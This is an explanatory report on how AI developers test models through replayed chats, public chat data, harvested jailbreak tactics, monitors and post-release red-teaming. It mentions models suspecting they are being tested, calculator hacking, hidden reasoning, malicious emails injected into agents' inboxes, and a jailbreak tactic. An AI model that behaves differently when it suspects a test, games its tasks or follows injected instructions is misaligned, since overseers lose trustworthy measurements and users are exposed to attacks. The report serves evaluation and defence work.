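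OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of Astra's simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. The apparent realism of GPT-5.2's ordinary chats may therefore not extend to newer models working as agents. Astra's advantage over Sol remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion.

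### What old conversations leave out

Deployment simulation addresses only the frequency problem, and only down to a certain rate. For the check after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues calculated that a new kind of misbehaviour would have to occur in about 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations for their audit of about 700,000 real conversations to be almost certain to catch it. At that rate it would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which keeps the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times under 5%.

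The calculation assumes that the audit detects everything that appears at least ten times, but there is little evidence for this. A test on a simulation of GPT-5.1 showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking, which first emerged with that model, but this is one fairly common behaviour and the test was retrospective. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would still occur about 70,000 times daily.

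Known behaviours are easier to count, and OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. Something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias this introduces. Extrapolating from the riskiest queries is another way to estimate lower rates.

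Taking more samples won't show a developer what a determined attacker will invent. People wrote the replayed messages for the old model, so the messages can't adapt to the new model's refusals. If some of them were jailbreak attempts, the simulation does show whether those attempts also work on the new model. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red-teaming.

The main study's sample was also limited to conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, and conversations with file attachments. Deliberate attacks may well be more common in the excluded traffic, because someone planning to misuse a model has an obvious reason to opt out of data sharing, and anyone attacking with a program would probably use the API.

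### WildChat and checks from outside

Outsiders can't repeat any of this on OpenAI's data because the conversations are private. OpenAI removes identifying details and publishes only totals and comparisons, so nobody else can regrade the answers or look for categories missing from its list.

The public WildChat collection, on which Schwarzer and Niekum tested their forecasts of offensive replies, is a partial substitute. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. They probably asked their more sensitive questions elsewhere. In one large sample, about two-thirds of the conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

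Public chat logs can give a rough estimate of how often a model will fail after release. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations on three GPT-5 models and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

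Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in use, although those conversations ended more than a year before the model existed.

Many signs of dishonesty appear in a model's private reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty much worse.

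The bigger weakness is in behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. WildChat is a collection of short chats from 2023 that hardly contains such behaviour, so it is a poor guide to what agents will do. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the rest. The average for misaligned behaviour is 3.6, even though those six are most of the categories in it, so the two figures must come from different calculations.

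Public conversations can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them on 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This close agreement is odd because Petri is meant to bring out rare, serious misbehaviour, while the replayed chats were ordinary. The researchers suggest that Petri's overall score may partly reflect common failings such as made-up facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

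An auditor who replays WildChat on another company's model can measure a failure rate but can't tell how inaccurate it is. OpenAI produced the error figures here by comparing the results with its own private traffic. These figures may not apply to other developers, especially since WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues urge other companies to make the same comparison.

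### Attacks that users invent

Some users attack chat models, and their attempts are useful for testing them. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from public forums in 2023. *WildTeaming* (2024) mined real chats for the tactics people used and used those tactics to seed automated attacks.

A tactic is more useful than a prompt because a program can reuse it. In the library example, the tactic is to ask for a letter written twenty years after the story ends. An attacker model can apply it to any novel or combine it with another trick. Automated searches tend to narrow to a few kinds of attack, so starting them from thousands of people's ideas should help keep the attacks varied and add some that neither the developer nor its attacker model would have thought of.

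Forums contain only the jailbreaks people are willing to publish, and someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak has good reason not to post it. Chat logs can include attempts that users never posted, but usually only the company that runs the model can read them. Attacks from either source lose most of their value as tests once a developer has trained a model to refuse them.

OpenAI uses its own logs in a similar way. To test the monitors around GPT-5.6, it combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and artificial examples of dangerous behaviour it hadn't yet seen in use. The monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk examples in biology and 80.6% in hacking. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so the share caught in everyday use may be higher.

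### Testing and repair after release

If a failure gets through all of these tests, developers have to deal with it while people are using the model. OpenAI says it keeps running automated red-teaming after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, add a defence and test again. A bug bounty can bring in more reports if it accepts jailbreaks, but OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, did not accept them.

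Some safeguards apply to accounts instead of individual prompts. If an account repeatedly sets off the monitors for hacking or biology, OpenAI may review, restrict or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so that one user's behaviour doesn't cause the others to lose access.

With Astra, OpenAI extended a monitor from its internal systems to outside customers. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions for steps the user didn't authorise, and can pause or end the session. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it reacts. It also can't automatically pause some API requests, because they contain nothing that links them to a single session.

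A new product can require new tests even when the model stays the same. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run on Astra continuously and handle email and other recurring work. No customer had used dots before, so OpenAI had no customer traffic to replay. Instead, it had a version of GPT-Red write 16,600 malicious emails and delivered them among harmless ones in 100 simulated runs, and none of the attacks succeeded.

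If the emails were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about one in 5,500 emails. If all the emails in a run tend to succeed or fail together, there were effectively only 100 tests, and the upper limit is 3% of runs. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI changed the rules and retested some scenarios, but says it is still working on known vulnerabilities that are hard to exploit.

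A published jailbreak does more harm the longer it keeps working. If people use one 100,000 times a day, the developer notices after two days, and the fix takes three more, it will be used 500,000 times. Better monitoring shortens the time to notice a jailbreak and a rapid-response team shortens the time to fix it, but neither helps much if a single use is enough to cause a disaster.

The published dates put only loose limits on repair times. OpenAI fixed everything that private testers found in GPT-5.6 within about five weeks of the start of testing, so no repair took much more than a month. Claude Fable 5 returned with its new classifier 19 days after the US government's order, but that period also included the dispute with the government.

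The effect of repair time depends on how quickly attackers find the next jailbreak. If each fix takes three days and attackers then need half a day to find another jailbreak, the model is vulnerable about 86% of the time, compared with about 9% if they need a month. Against attackers as quick as the UK AI Security Institute's experts, who had inside information, even a three-day repair would leave the model vulnerable most of the time.
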